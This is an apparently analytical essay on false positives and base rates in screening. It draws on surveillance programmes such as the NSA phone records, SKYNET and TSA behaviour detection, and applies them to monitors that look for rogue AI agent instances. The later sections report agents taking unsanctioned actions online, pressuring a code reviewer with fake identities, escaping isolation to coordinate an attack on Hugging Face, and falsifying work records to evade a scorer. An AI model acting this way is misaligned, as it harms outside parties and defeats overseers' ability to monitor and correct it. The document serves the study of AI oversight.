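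New guidance on nominations followed in July 2010, and GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) found that agencies were submitting more information than before but worried about how to process it all. An update to GAO (2007) records that by April 2011 officials routinely screened air passengers against a larger part of the watchlist. A few years earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had told GAO that using more records would expand misidentifications "to unjustifiable proportions without a measurable increase in security".

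The department may have had good reasons to change its mind, since it had by then taken over name matching from the airlines. But ClearanceJobs' *Terrorist watchlist procedures need more oversight* (2012) reported that no federal body was responsible for routinely assessing the effects of the changes. A failed bombing makes the news, while a few thousand more delayed travellers don't, so after an attack officials have a strong incentive to widen a list and little incentive to measure the harm to travellers.

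Complaints offer one of the few outside checks on such a list. Of the watchlist records that the screening centre examined because of complaints between January 2005 and February 2007, 45% needed correction or removal. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) gives newer figures for American citizens, nationals and permanent residents. They made about 20,000 complaints about travel screening between December 2021 and September 2023, but only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. The outcomes were:

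| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less severe list | 9 | 3% |

About a third of the complainants who were on the list therefore came off it. This isn't the error rate of the whole list, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a good case, and some of those removed may have belonged on the list when they were added. But most people on the list can't find out that they're on it, since the government generally neither confirms nor denies it, so they can't easily complain.

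### The NSA's phone records

After the 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting the records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. An analyst started with a suspect's number, listed everyone that number had been in contact with, then listed those people's contacts, and so on for up to three steps.

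This too starts from a known suspect, but the grounds for suspicion weaken quickly with each step. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, calculated in its January 2014 report that if every phone has 75 new contacts, three steps from a single suspect reach more than 420,000 phones. At that distance the share of terrorists can hardly be much higher than in the general population, so the base-rate problem is about as severe as in a search of everyone.

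The FBI had to follow up the NSA's tips, and it twice reviewed how useful they were. The results became public in 2015, when the government declassified a report by the inspectors general of several agencies. The first review sampled tips from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2% were significant, meaning that they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. The second review looked at leads from August 2004 to January 2006 that the NSA got by listening to calls, and found no significant ones.

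Schneier wrote in 2006, citing the *New York Times*, that every one of the NSA's tips was a false alarm. The FBI's first review suggests that he slightly overstated the problem. An agent who worked through a hundred tips might expect one to produce a useful result, which could include recruiting an informant.

Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Without Scrutiny* says that after Edward Snowden leaked details of the programme in 2013, officials defended it by claiming it had disrupted numerous terrorist attacks. It notes that a claim about attacks that never happened is hard to confirm. The oversight board, which had access to classified files, tried to confirm the claim. Its 2014 report found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It did find one case in which the records arguably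 helped to identify an unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to a militant group in Somalia.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspect. In 2018 the NSA still received more than 434 million call records (counting duplicates) from just 11 targets. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, according to the board's 2020 report. Two of the 15 contained information the FBI didn't already have. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation. The NSA had shut the programme down by the time the board's report came out.

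These reviews measured what the records added to other methods, which is a harder test than precision. A tip about a real terrorist whom the FBI already knew would count as correct when measuring precision but add nothing. An AI defender could fail the same way if it mostly flagged rogue instances that simpler security software had already stopped.

### SKYNET and the journalist

The NSA also tried the kind of pattern search that Jonas and Harper thought hopeless. In 2015 *The Intercept* published NSA slides from 2012 about SKYNET, a programme that used machine learning to look for al-Qaeda couriers among 55 million Pakistani phone users. It scored users on factors such as their calls, how often they travelled between certain cities and how often they changed SIM cards.

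The slides report a false-positive rate of 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. A later version of the detector lowered the rate to 0.008%. Among 55 million people, the earlier version would wrongly flag 99,000 and the later one 4,400. Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers for half of the later version's alarms to be true.

If those error rates held for AI agents, the later version would be a fairly good defender. In the running example, it would catch 50 rogues and raise about 80 false alarms, a precision of 38%. None of the agent monitors described earlier comes close to that. But the NSA had only seven known couriers to train and test on, far too few to measure how many a detector misses. It estimated false alarms on a sample of about 100,000 phones, where a rate of 0.008% means eight people. Jonas and Harper's complaint about the lack of past cases applies to testing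 a detector as much as to training it.

Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and his work took him to the places couriers go and put him in touch with the people they meet. He is an example of a hard negative. The NSA's slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

Commentators disagree about whether such scores ever led to a killing. A 2016 article in *Ars Technica* suggested that SKYNET might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Martin Robbins replied in the *Guardian* that the slides contain no evidence of this. They describe a way of finding couriers, whom an intelligence agency would probably rather follow than kill, and they don't show that anyone acted on a score alone. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging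 that he was on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim because he hadn't plausibly connected SKYNET to such a list.

Robbins's argument is more convincing on the published evidence. The number of people a system wrongly flags is an upper limit on the harm it does, and the actual harm depends on what happens to them after they are flagged. Nobody outside the government knows what happened to the people flagged in this case, so the slides can't show that the programme was harmless either.

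### Watching passengers for signs of stress

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million on a programme in which trained officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. An officer who saw enough of these signs in a passenger referred them for a closer search and questioning, and could then call the police.

GAO's report of November 2013 counted the results at 49 airports in 2011 and 2012. Officers made about 61,000 referrals. They called the police in about 8,700 of these cases, and the police arrested 365 people, or 0.6% of those referred. The arrests could be for any reason, and an earlier GAO report had found that the usual grounds were immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents. GAO didn't know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. At least 16 people later linked to terrorist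 plots had passed through airports where the officers were working.

GAO also reviewed four meta-analyses, which together covered more than 400 studies, and concluded that people can spot deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. It recommended that Congress and the TSA limit the programme's funding.

The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing its own 2011 study, which found that the officers picked out "high-risk" passengers about nine times as often as random selection would. GAO found flaws in that study's data. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't justify the programme. The study defined high-risk passengers as those with false documents or grounds for arrest, because there were no terrorists to count. Also, nine times a very small base rate is still a very small rate, as the arrest figures show.

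### Passenger records in the European Union

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send governments the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Computers compare these details with police databases and with set criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. An official must review each hit before any other authority acts on it.

The EU Court of Justice examined the system in case C-817/19 (2022) and reported that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated check in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false positives. The European Commission had published similar figures for 2019. Out of every million passengers, the check flagged about 5,900 (0.59%), and officials passed on the details of about 1,100 (0.11%) to the police or another authority.

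The court called the number of wrong hits "fairly substantial" but upheld the directive by reading its limits strictly. Human review was central to that reading. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. One reason was that if reviewers can't tell why the program raised a hit, they can't properly judge whether it was right, and passengers can't properly challenge it. A defender built on a neural network would create the same problem if it gave a score without reasons.

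### What the numbers measure

Four of the five programmes have figures on what became of their alarms, but each of them checked for something different.

| Programme | Alarms | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| US watchlist, 2003–2007 | Calls about a possible match | The person was on the list | 53% |
| EU passenger records, 2018–2019 | Automated hits | An official upheld the hit | At most 17% |
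| NSA tips, 2001–2004 | Tips in the FBI's sample | The tip helped to identify or deport a suspect or recruit an informant | 1.2% |
| TSA behaviour detection, 2011–2012 | Referrals | The police made an arrest, for any reason | 0.6% |

No row gives the share of alarms that pointed to a terrorist. That share must be lower than the figure in the watchlist row, because officials released most of the people they matched. It is probably far lower than the figure in the TSA row. The critics were therefore right that most alarms would be false.

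The critics were less right that false alarms would make every system useless. The watchlist's call centre and the EU's reviewers dismissed large numbers of wrong hits, and the agencies still thought the programmes worth having. K. A. Taipale, a lawyer who wrote about data mining and security in the years after 2001, argued that the critics' arithmetic assumes a system no sensible agency would build, in which the whole population takes a single test and the agency acts at once against everyone who fails. Real systems screen in stages, he argued, and each later stage examines a smaller group in which the targets are less rare. One of Schneier's readers made the same point using medicine, where doctors screen many people with a cheap test and then use a better one on those who test positive.

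Two-stage screening is a good answer to Schneier's 27 million alarms a day, but the second stage has to be much better than the first and practical to run on every alarm. The EU's reviewers seem to have had such a stage, at least for dismissing obvious errors. The FBI agents who followed up the NSA's tips had to do slow, laborious legwork on each one, and almost none of it produced anything useful. The reader who defended two-stage screening thought it would fail for terrorist plots, because the first stage would be so poor that the second would be wasted effort.

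The best evidence for surveillance comes from a programme that targets specific people rather than screening everyone. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA read the communications of chosen foreigners abroad, and it had about 89,000 such targets in 2013. In July 2014, the oversight board that had found little value in the phone records judged this programme valuable. It reviewed about 50 counterterrorism cases to which the programme had contributed, and in roughly 30 of them the government had first learned of a terrorist or plot from the intercepts.

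That finding deserves weight because the same board had looked at similar evidence six months earlier and reached the opposite conclusion about a different programme. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board's staff largely praised Section 702 again in 2026. That endorsement deserves less weight because the board by then had only one member, a Republican, after President Trump had pushed its three Democrats to resign.

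Section 702 doesn't show that Jonas and Harper were wrong, because its analysts choose each target for a reason, which is closer to following leads than to mining data. Chatham House (2019) defends prediction more directly. It argues that states already make predictions when they try to prevent attacks rather than react to them, and that well-regulated AI could do this while respecting rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination better than current practice does. This may be true of future systems, but the regulation would have to require a routine count of errors, which most of the five programmes lacked.

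### People and AI instances compared

Much of this applies to a search for rogue AI instances, which involves the same arithmetic and the same shortage of confirmed cases to learn from. An agent that tests its own company's security resembles a rogue, much as Zaidan resembled a courier, because their legitimate jobs require suspicious behaviour. If defenders share a list of suspect agents or patterns, one wrong entry could stop harmless instances at every company that uses the list, as one wrongly completed form stopped Ibrahim at airports and consulates. The operators of a defender will face the same temptation to widen its criteria after a rogue instance does something spectacular.

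AI instances also differ from people in ways that should make false alarms easier to find and correct. The most basic difference is that an operator can log everything an instance does. The agencies that searched for terrorists had only partial information, such as a name, a list of calls or nervous behavior in a queue, and often lacked the context that would have cleared the person. The record of an AI agent can include every command it ran, every message it sent and the instructions it received. A reviewer who sees that the operator asked for a security test can dismiss the alarm in seconds.

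An operator can also copy an instance and run the copy in a closed environment. If a suspicious agent asks for a password, the defender can replay the moment several times under different circumstances and see what the copy does with the password, which no investigator can do with a person. Copying also helps with the lack of past cases, because researchers can plant as many rogue instances as they need, whereas the NSA had only seven couriers as examples.

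Finally, an operator can pause an instance and resume it later with its memory intact. If the alarm proves false within a minute, the instance may lose only that minute. By contrast, Ibrahim lost her visa, and the screening centre took an average of 67 days to close a complaint during the period the inspector general examined.

Each of these advantages has limits. Logs can contain customers' private data, which an operator may have promised not to read, and an instance that has copied itself to an outside machine no longer appears in them. A replay can't reproduce the outside world exactly, since websites change and other people won't send the same messages twice. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, as Hendrycks feared. Deliberately created rogues may differ from those that arise unprompted, so a defender that reliably detects the first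 kind could miss the second. Pausing an instance isn't harmless if something depends on it at that moment, as when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

Instances of the same model are also far more alike than people are. Two innocent travellers rarely share a name, a birth date and a travel history, but 10,000 instances of one model may all react to a software update by running the same odd command. A defender that mistakes this command for an attack will flag all of them within minutes. The false-positive rate could therefore be low for months and then jump, so an operator who measured it in a quiet week would badly underestimate how high it can go. The similarity also helps reviewers, because one who works out why a single instance raised an alarm has probably explained the other 9,999 alarms.

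Complaints from the people affected exposed many of the watchlist's errors. An AI instance has no procedure for complaining. Its operator might complain for it, but an operator who runs thousands of agents may not notice that a few have stopped, or may assume they crashed. Unless the defender reports every intervention to the instance's operator, wrongful shutdowns could go undiscovered for even longer than the mistake that put Ibrahim on the No Fly list.

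## How rare rogue instances are and why the figure is hard to know

Nobody has measured the share of running AI instances that are rogue, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 used so far is an assumption. If 1 instance in 100 were rogue, half of the flags from the running example's detector would be correct, but if 1 in a million were rogue, only about 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct. Published counts of misbehaving agents differ by at least as much as those two rates, partly because researchers count different things in different places.

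### Actions, runs and models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it.

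AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model used in 43 of the runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in 35. The same events give very different base rates depending on the unit:

| Unit | Rogue | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| All runs | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
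| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| Actions, if each run had 500 | 19 | 61,000 | 0.03% |

The 500 actions per run are invented for the sake of the comparison, but agents on such tasks do work through many steps.

The right unit for the base rate depends on what the defender does. Its operator needs the share of actions that are rogue if it blocks single commands, or the share of instances that are rogue if it shuts down whole instances. The false-positive rate has to use the same unit, because combining a base rate per session with a false-positive rate per action gives a meaningless precision.

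Longer sessions also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose one action in a million is rogue, independently of the others. A session of 100 actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a rogue action, and a session of 10,000 actions has a chance of about 1 in 100. The share of rogue sessions could therefore rise a hundredfold even if the model is no more likely to go rogue on any given action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

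A base rate also needs a time period. In the running example, 100 instances are rogue at any one moment. That could mean that 100 instances go rogue each day and stay rogue for a day, or that 2,400 go rogue each day and defenders stop each one after an hour. Stopping rogue instances faster lowers the number at any moment, even if just as many go rogue.

### Rates from tests and rates from ordinary use

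AISI's 8% comes from test runs, not from deployed agents. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

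OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use suggests much lower rates. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the system in use in March 2026 reviewed tens of millions of agent records. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions and deceiving the user, each affected less than 1% of traffic. The system found no scheming or sabotage.

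"Less than 1%" could still mean a rate almost a hundred times that of the running example. Some traffic was also unmonitored, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that this was less than 0.1% of the total, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Even 0.01% of a million instances is 100, enough to include every rogue instance in the running example. An instance trying to avoid the monitors would also have a reason to run in those set-ups.

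The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also unmonitored in this sense. The incident began in internal security evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, which summarises the company's October 2026 account of its monitors. The clean record from March may have been accurate for everyday coding work, but it did not cover those evaluations.

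By October, OpenAI was monitoring every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. In September, the monitors had caught another model 15 minutes after it reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Wider monitoring is likely to raise the number of known cases even if agents behave no worse, so a rise in reported incidents is poor evidence that rogue instances are becoming more common.

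Published case lists have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A company chooses such cases because they are notable, so dividing six by the number of agents OpenAI ran would not give a base rate.

A better comparison comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model as a judge to look for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. One category was "monitor evasion", meaning that an agent weakened the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission, for example by merging code into a project's main branch. The judge rated a case severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

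A judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. The same judge flagged it in 0.0% of Transluce's own traffic, which after rounding means at most one of 3,671 sessions. The rates differ by a factor of at least 70, so even "coding agents in real use" is too broad a setting to have one base rate.

Most of these severe cases would probably count as rogue here, since the user would have stopped the agent. If 1.9% of instances were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, the running example's detector would have a precision of 66% instead of 1%. But an agent that merges its own code without asking is a much smaller problem than one that breaks into another company, and the base rate of break-ins could be thousands of times lower. An operator who wants a defender for break-ins would therefore need a separate estimate of their base rate.

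The evidence points both ways on whether tests overstate or understate how often models misbehave, so it may be hard to correct for the error. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured, and it paused access. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes an OpenAI study in which models that reason a lot about how they are being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. If models behaved well only when watched, as Hendrycks worries, one would expect the opposite.

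### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a reviewer who never misses a rogue examines n instances chosen at random and finds no rogues. If the true base rate is b, the chance of finding none is (1 − b)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when b is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

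To rule out a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer therefore has to check about 30,000 cases and find no rogue instances. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who checked only 10,000 cases would have a 37% chance of finding none. At an hour per case, checking 30,000 cases would take one full-time reviewer about 15 years.

Finding one rogue instance in 30,000 cases would also leave the base rate very uncertain, because that result is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

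The existing samples are small by this standard. In AISI's test, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. That rules out only rates above about 7%, and only for those five models taken together under AISI's conditions. If Transluce's 3,671 sessions contained no severe monitor evasion, the true rate could still be 8 in 10,000.

With OpenAI's tens of millions of records, the rule can give a much lower limit. If none of 10 million records contained sabotage, the limit would be 3 in 10 million, assuming that the reviewer always recognises a rogue instance. If the monitor has 50% recall, the limit doubles to 6 in 10 million, which is still very low. But if the monitor cannot detect carefully hidden sabotage, 10 million clean records set no limit on how common that kind of sabotage is.

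### Working back from the number of flags

An operator who can't examine thousands of instances by hand may try to calculate the base rate from the number of flags. The share of instances that a detector flags, q, is made up of caught rogues and false alarms:

q = b × r + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

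**b = (q − f) / (r − f)**

In the running example, the detector flags 10,098 of the million instances, so q is 0.010098. With a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the formula gives 0.000098 / 0.98, or 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The method works well for a common disease. For something this rare, it subtracts two almost equal numbers, and a tiny error in either of them swamps the result. Suppose the operator sees the same 10,098 flags but has slightly different beliefs about the detector:

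| False-positive rate | Estimated rogues in a million |
|---:|---:|
| 0.98% | 304 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.02% | −104 |

If the operator assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and the true rate is 0.98%, the real number of rogue instances is about three times the estimate. An error of the same size in the other direction would make the calculated number negative.

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 3.8 million instances known to be harmless, nearly four times the whole population in the example. Even an operator who knew the exact error rates couldn't tell whether there were any rogues, because the number of false alarms among the 999,900 harmless instances varies by chance, typically by about 100 in either direction. The operator's estimate would be 100 rogues, give or take 200.

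Examining instances gives a much better answer. In the example, investigators who work through all 10,098 flags find 99 rogues. If they then examine 30,000 unflagged instances at random and find no rogues, the rule of three limits the missed rogues to about 99 among the 989,902 unflagged instances. The total is therefore between 99 and about 200. This takes about 40,000 examinations but doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate.

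OpenAI already collects something like the second sample. Diario TI reports that the company passes a random 5% of the traffic its first detectors don't flag to a stronger check, because it is still finding out whether those detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the running example, 5% would be about 49,500 instances. If that sample contained no rogues, the limit on missed rogues would fall to about 60. But the stronger check is also an AI system, so the true limit is higher by an unknown amount.

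The correction is still useful where misbehaviour is more common, as with Zhang's figure of 1.9%. In Transluce's own traffic, the same judge flagged at most one severe case in 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate there is very unlikely to have been above 0.15%. Most of the cases in Zhang's figure must therefore be real, unless the judge makes far more mistakes on SWE-chat sessions. It might, because Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector's false-positive rate can change a lot from one kind of traffic to another.

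### Rogues that come in groups

The discussion so far has assumed that each instance goes rogue independently of the others. The Hugging Face incident shows how wrong this assumption can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a security evaluation for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

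The 700 were 58% of the 1,200 agents in contact. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the agents launched. A strict auditor might count all 1,200 as rogue, because none had permission to communicate. The counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

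These agents did not go rogue independently. Many had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete, and the agents also influenced each other. More than 50 joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message, and one became an organiser that handed out hundreds of assignments. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this organiser.

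AISI saw the same thing on a smaller scale when one of its agents left accounts and instructions behind in public, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore not 10 independent cases. Under METR's definition of a rogue deployment, which counts a "set of agents" as a single case, the Hugging Face attack would be one case rather than 700.

To see how grouping changes a defender's task, suppose the million instances consist of 1,000 fleets. Each fleet contains 1,000 copies of one model with the same instructions. Either every copy in a fleet is rogue or none is, and the chance that a given fleet is rogue is 1 in 10,000. The average number of rogues is still 100, but the operator would never actually see 100:

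| | Independent rogues | Rogue fleets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of rogues | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that there are none | practically zero | 90% |
| Usual number if there are any | 80 to 120 | 1,000 |

Nine times out of ten, this operator would find no rogues, however carefully they searched, and might conclude that the risk was tiny. The rule of three does little to prevent this mistake. If the operator examines 30,000 copies that all come from 30 fleets, the sample contains only 30 independent cases, and finding no rogues rules out only rates above about 10%. Examining one copy from each of the 1,000 fleets would be better, but would lower that limit only to 0.3%.

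Weaker correlation within groups also reduces the effective sample size. Survey statisticians calculate that size by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases taken from each group and ρ is the correlation between two members of the same group. With 1,000 copies per fleet and a correlation of only 0.01, a sample of 30,000 is equivalent to about 2,700 independent cases.

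Grouping makes the base rate harder to measure, but it can make rogues much easier to find. With the running example's detector, a harmless fleet produces about 10 alarms and rarely more than 20, while a rogue fleet produces about 990. An operator who acts only when a fleet has more than, say, 100 alarms would catch practically every rogue fleet. This pooled alarm would have a precision close to 100%, compared with 1% for a single alarm.

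Even a bad detector could distinguish a rogue fleet from a harmless one. StepShield's fixed rules flagged 86% of rogue sessions and 78% of clean ones, which made them nearly useless on single sessions. Over a fleet of 1,000 copies, they would raise about 860 alarms if the fleet was rogue and 780 if it was harmless, and chance would change these totals by only about 10 or 15. Flagging fleets with more than 840 alarms would catch 97% of rogue fleets, and about 98% of the flagged fleets would be rogue.

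This result is too optimistic in most real cases because it assumes that false alarms are independent across copies, but copies of one model often raise false alarms for the same reason. In the worst case, the detector flags either every copy in a harmless fleet or none. If it flags 1% of the harmless fleets this way, 10 fleets will each raise 1,000 false alarms, while the expected number of rogue fleets is only 0.1. Precision is then back to 1%, and an operator who trusts the pooled alarm will wrongly shut down thousands of instances at once.

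Pooling also works only if most of the fleet misbehaves. If only 10 of a fleet's 1,000 copies are rogue, the fleet raises about 20 alarms instead of 10, and about three of the 1,000 harmless fleets would raise at least that many by chance. A single rogue copy adds one alarm to the usual 10, which nobody would notice.

The operator also has to know which instances belong to the same fleet. Sorting instances by model would not have isolated the Hugging Face attackers, because the evaluation used several models. The agents shared an evaluation and a means of communication. A defender that wants to pool alarms may need to group instances by what they are working on and whom they communicate with, which it may not know in advance.

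### When enforcement changes the base rate

If potential rogue instances consider the risk of getting caught, the base rate depends partly on what the operator does. Game theorists have studied this kind of situation since the 1960s, when they began using "inspection games" to work out how often to check that a country was keeping an arms-control treaty.

Suppose that checking an instance costs the operator $1 and always reveals whether it is rogue, that an unchecked rogue does $10,000 of damage, and that an instance gains by going rogue only if nobody checks it. If more than 1 instance in 10,000 is rogue, checks save more than they cost, so the operator checks every instance and potential rogues hold back. Once the base rate falls below 1 in 10,000, checks cost more than they save, so the operator stops checking and the rogues return. The base rate is stable only at 1 in 10,000, which is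 the cost of a check divided by the damage an unchecked rogue does.

In this model, a harsher penalty for rogues reduces checking but leaves the base rate at the balance point unchanged, because that rate depends only on the operator's own costs. If an instance gains g from going rogue and loses P from getting caught, the operator must check a share g / (g + P) of instances to make going rogue not worthwhile. That share is 10% if the loss is nine times the gain and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

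Cheaper checks make rogues rarer. At 10 cents per check, the balance moves to 1 in 100,000, or 10 rogues among the million instances. The running example's detector would then catch about 10 rogues and still raise 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A manager who judged the defender by its precision, or by the number of rogues it caught, might well shut it down, even though both figures fell because the defender had made rogues rarer.

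It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI agents. An agent that misreads its instructions doesn't weigh the odds of getting caught, so checks can stop it but not deter it. The model better fits the companies and people who run agents, since they decide how tightly to contain them and can lose money if one escapes. The model may also fit agents that understand how people evaluate them.

The Hugging Face incident offers some discouraging evidence about such agents. Many of them wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

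Expecting a check thus led these agents to hide their behaviour rather than change it. If other agents do the same, stricter enforcement could lower the detector's recall, so that it raises fewer flags even though the number of rogues stays the same. An operator who put the new flag rate and the old recall into the Rogan–Gladen formula would wrongly conclude that rogues had become rarer. To check whether they had, someone would have to examine a large random sample of unflagged instances, using evidence that those instances couldn't have altered.

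## How choosing defenders for recall lowers their precision

An operator choosing among several defenders may well keep the one that catches the most rogue instances. But a defender's recall can rise either because it gets better at telling rogue instances from harmless ones or just because it flags more readily. Making it flag more readily is much easier, but also produces many more false alarms.

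### Better discrimination and lower thresholds

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, separates these two changes. Suppose a defender gives every instance a suspicion score. In the theory's simplest version, the equal-variance model, the scores of harmless instances form a bell curve, and the scores of rogue instances form another with the same spread but a higher average. Two numbers then describe the defender:

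- Discrimination, d, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.
- The threshold, t, is the score above which the defender flags an instance, in standard deviations above the harmless average.

If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, then:

**recall = Φ(d − t)**

**false-positive rate = Φ(−t)**

Changing the threshold moves a defender along its ROC curve. A defender that is better at telling rogue instances from others has a higher curve, so it can catch more rogues with the same number of false alarms.

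The table shows a defender with a discrimination of 4 in the running example of 1,000,000 instances and 100 rogues.

| Recall | Threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 3.16 | 0.08% | about 790 | 9% |
| 95% | 2.36 | 0.93% | about 9,300 | 1% |
| 99% | 1.67 | 4.7% | about 47,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.91 | 18% | about 181,000 | 0.05% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99% catches 4 more rogues and adds about 38,000 false alarms. An operator who picked 38,000 instances at random would also expect to find about 4 rogues, so the defender's scores are barely better than random selection at finding these last 4.

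Beyond a certain point, lowering the threshold adds flagged instances that are less likely to be rogue than instances picked at random. A score halfway between the rogue and harmless averages is equally common in both groups. For this defender, that score is 2, and a threshold of 2 gives a recall of 97.7%. Lower scores are more common among harmless instances, so a defender that flags an instance scoring below 2 does so despite evidence that it is harmless.

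Better discrimination reduces false alarms without lowering recall. At 99% recall, a defender with a discrimination of 5 would raise about 3,800 false alarms instead of 47,000. With a discrimination of 6, it would raise about 120, and nearly half of its alarms would be true.

A discrimination of 4 is generous, since the agent monitors tabulated earlier range from about 1.6 to 3.5 when their published error rates are put into the same model. The running example's usual detector, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, is higher still, at about 4.7.

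Real scores may not follow bell curves. Hard negatives give the harmless curve a longer upper tail. If 1% of harmless instances scored two standard deviations higher than the rest, false alarms at 80% recall would rise from about 790 to about 2,000, and precision would fall from 9% to 4%. The model therefore probably overestimates a strict defender's precision. At 99% recall, the defender flags so many ordinary instances that the hard negatives would hardly matter.

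### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to lie detector tests for staff at US nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed the area under the polygraph's ROC curve was 0.90, which means a discrimination of about 1.8 in the equal-variance model, and compared two thresholds.

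| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The looser one catches six more, with about 260 extra false alarms for each additional spy caught. The council called the choice between the two unacceptable and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

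Even these figures are too favorable to the polygraph. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, and the council thought such studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field. In most of them, researchers asked volunteers about a mock crime, whereas screeners ask vague questions about a whole career. A trained spy might also use countermeasures.

The council warned against taking its exact numbers literally, because it had chosen the equal-variance model for convenience. It expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any plausible curve. It also found that the base rate mattered far more than the accuracy or the threshold. When half of the people tested are lying, as may be true of criminal suspects, a polygraph with an area under the curve of 0.80 that catches half of the liars has a precision of 81%. With one liar in 1,000, the same test has a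 precision of 0.4%. A good record in criminal cases is therefore weak evidence that a test would work well in screening.

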